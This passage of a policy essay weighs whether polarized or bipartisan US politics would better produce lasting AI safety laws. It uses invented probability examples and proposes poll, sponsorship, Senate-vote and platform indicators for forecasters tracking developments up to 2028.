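The second row is for people who expect the greatest danger within a few years. A law that Congress repeals in 2033 could still have reduced the danger in 2030, so the calculation omits whether the law survives, and the bipartisan advantage shrinks. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his median date for AI that improves itself. A date that early would make durability less important for AI laws than for most laws.

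The third row adds laws that make things worse, such as a ban on state safety rules with no federal ones. Each such law is assumed to do half as much harm as a strong safety law does good. In the polarized country, the other party has the same 0.09 chance of passing a lasting law of its own, which subtracts 0.045. In the bipartisan country, there is a 0.3 chance that the parties agree on the harmful law instead, and a 0.9 chance that it survives, which subtracts 0.135. Because bipartisan support helps harmful laws last too, the polarized country now does better unless the compromise is at least half as strong as the one-party law.

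A law's benefit may not be proportional to its strength either. An audit that is half as thorough might catch almost no dangerous models if their problems are well hidden. But a weak law can create an agency that Congress later strengthens, which would make the law more valuable than its first-year strength suggests.

### Would it help if one party owned AI safety?

Some advocates might prefer a partisan fight over AI safety to having politicians neglect it. Few voters choose candidates because of AI, and politicians can usually ignore an issue like that. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, but notes that it didn't appear in Gallup's latest poll of voters' priorities.

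A party that made AI safety its cause would talk about it in every campaign, hire people who understood it, and have a bill ready when it won. This would fit Egan's finding that parties keep spending money and passing laws on the issues they own. In the invented example, ownership might raise the chance that the party legislates once in power from 0.6 to 0.9, which would raise the polarized score from 0.09 to 0.135.

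The increase in attention might not need to be large. A LessWrong commenter argues, in response to *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI*, that voters' top concerns are so scattered that AI could fairly easily become as prominent as immigration. That would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire. A party that campaigned on AI safety could also become a useful critic, since it would have good reason to investigate an administration that neglected the issue.

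However, when one party takes up an issue, the other can become more opposed to it. Climate change became a leading Democratic issue, and Republican voters grew more skeptical of it. If one party's adoption of AI safety raised the chance of legislation to 0.9 but cut the law's chance of survival from one-half to one-third, the polarized scenario's score would return to 0.09, and a treaty would be less likely than before.

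Egan also found that rigid activists make lawmakers less responsive to the public on the issues their party owns. If those activists cared mainly about jobs and data centers, a party could own AI as an issue and still do little about catastrophic risk. Neither party was ready to own it in 2026. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) described the Democrats' ideas as one-off proposals, mostly from the party's left, that most of the party hadn't taken up.

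Timing is also a problem, because Trump could veto a Democratic bill until January 2029. Waiting has drawbacks whichever strategy one prefers. According to Transformer, the analyst Anton Leicht wanted Congress to accept the flawed June draft because it would start building federal institutions immediately, while waiting for a better bill from a Democratic Congress would use up time.

An issue can also get attention without either party owning it. Data centers became a major topic in 2026 while voters in both parties opposed them. If Democrats and Republicans competed to look tougher on AI risk, that would bring most of the benefits of ownership with less of the backlash. The competition would probably be unstable, because one party might win it. But on balance it looks better than ownership by either party, except to someone who thinks any law both parties could accept would be nearly worthless.

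### How to tell which world is arriving

Four kinds of public evidence can distinguish a polarized United States from a bipartisan one. The thresholds below are judgments, chosen so that forecasters can check them with little dispute.

| Sign | Both for rules | Both for racing | Parties opposed | Agreement, no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical poll question | Majorities of both want stricter rules; gap under 20 points | Majorities of both put speed ahead of caution | Majorities on opposite sides; gap over 30 points | Majorities of both want stricter rules |
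| Sponsors of frontier safety bills | At least 10 from each party, and 30% from the smaller group | Few from either party | Under 10% from one party | Balanced, but fewer than 10 from each |
| Senate vote on a stand-alone bill | Most of both parties vote for binding rules | Most of both vote to block state rules without federal ones | Most of one party in favor, under 10% of the other | No vote |
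| 2028 platforms | Both name duties for developers | Both promise speed and name no duties | One names duties; the other promises to block or repeal them | Both praise safety and name no duties |

A forecaster should compare only identical poll questions from the same pollster. In a poll of 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans, the margin of error is about 7 points for the gap between the parties, and about 10 points for a change in that gap between two such polls. A forecaster should therefore count a gap over 30 points only if it appears in two surveys in a row. A gap that large would also be a late signal. The gap on whether the effects of global warming had begun passed 30 points only after 2007, about a decade after party leaders split over the Kyoto treaty. A 10-point rise in the gap within two years, measured in large surveys, is a better early warning.

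**Sponsors.** The count should include every sponsor, because lawmakers often recruit the first few in pairs, one from each party. It should leave out bills on other AI subjects. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists an AI civil rights bill led by Democrats in both chambers and a bill on Medicare payments for AI health services led by Republicans in both, but neither is evidence of how the parties divide on frontier safety. Bills on children's safety should be left out too. A table from the American Action Forum includes a chatbot bill by Ted Cruz, who also led the Senate campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws.

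**Votes.** The Senate thresholds are the shares of Republican senators whose votes Democrats would need. Ending a filibuster would take four Republicans, or 9%, so a law could pass while the parties remained almost completely opposed. Approving a treaty would take eleven, or 25%. Votes on large packages, such as the 2025 budget bill, shouldn't count.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, but Engadget's *Election 2024* found that both candidates' plans lacked specifics on regulating AI. According to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI*, no candidate had mentioned AI in a general election presidential debate before September 10 of that year. In 2028, general statements in favor of safety will be weak evidence of what candidates believe, because they will probably use cautious language in the general election whatever their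 views, as the LessWrong post on the primaries argues. A promise of a specific requirement, such as outside audits, is much harder to take back. If a party writes no platform, as Republicans chose not to in 2020, the nominee's published plans can be used instead.

When the signs conflict, votes deserve the most weight and polls the least, because a senator who votes for a rule risks angering donors and party leaders, while a person answering a poll risks nothing. By December 2026, polls still showed majorities of both parties in favor of stricter rules, with gaps of roughly 20 points. Most sponsors of the newest frontier bills were Democrats, but none of the bills had enough sponsors to meet a threshold, and the Senate hadn't voted. Together, these signs are closest to the scenario of agreement without a law.

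A forecaster following only one question could ask how many Republican senators will vote for a stand-alone bill with binding duties for frontier developers before the end of 2028. Eleven or more would be strong evidence that both parties support rules enough to make a treaty conceivable. Three or fewer would suggest that the country is polarized. If there is no vote by then, the parties will have agreed only in principle for another two years.
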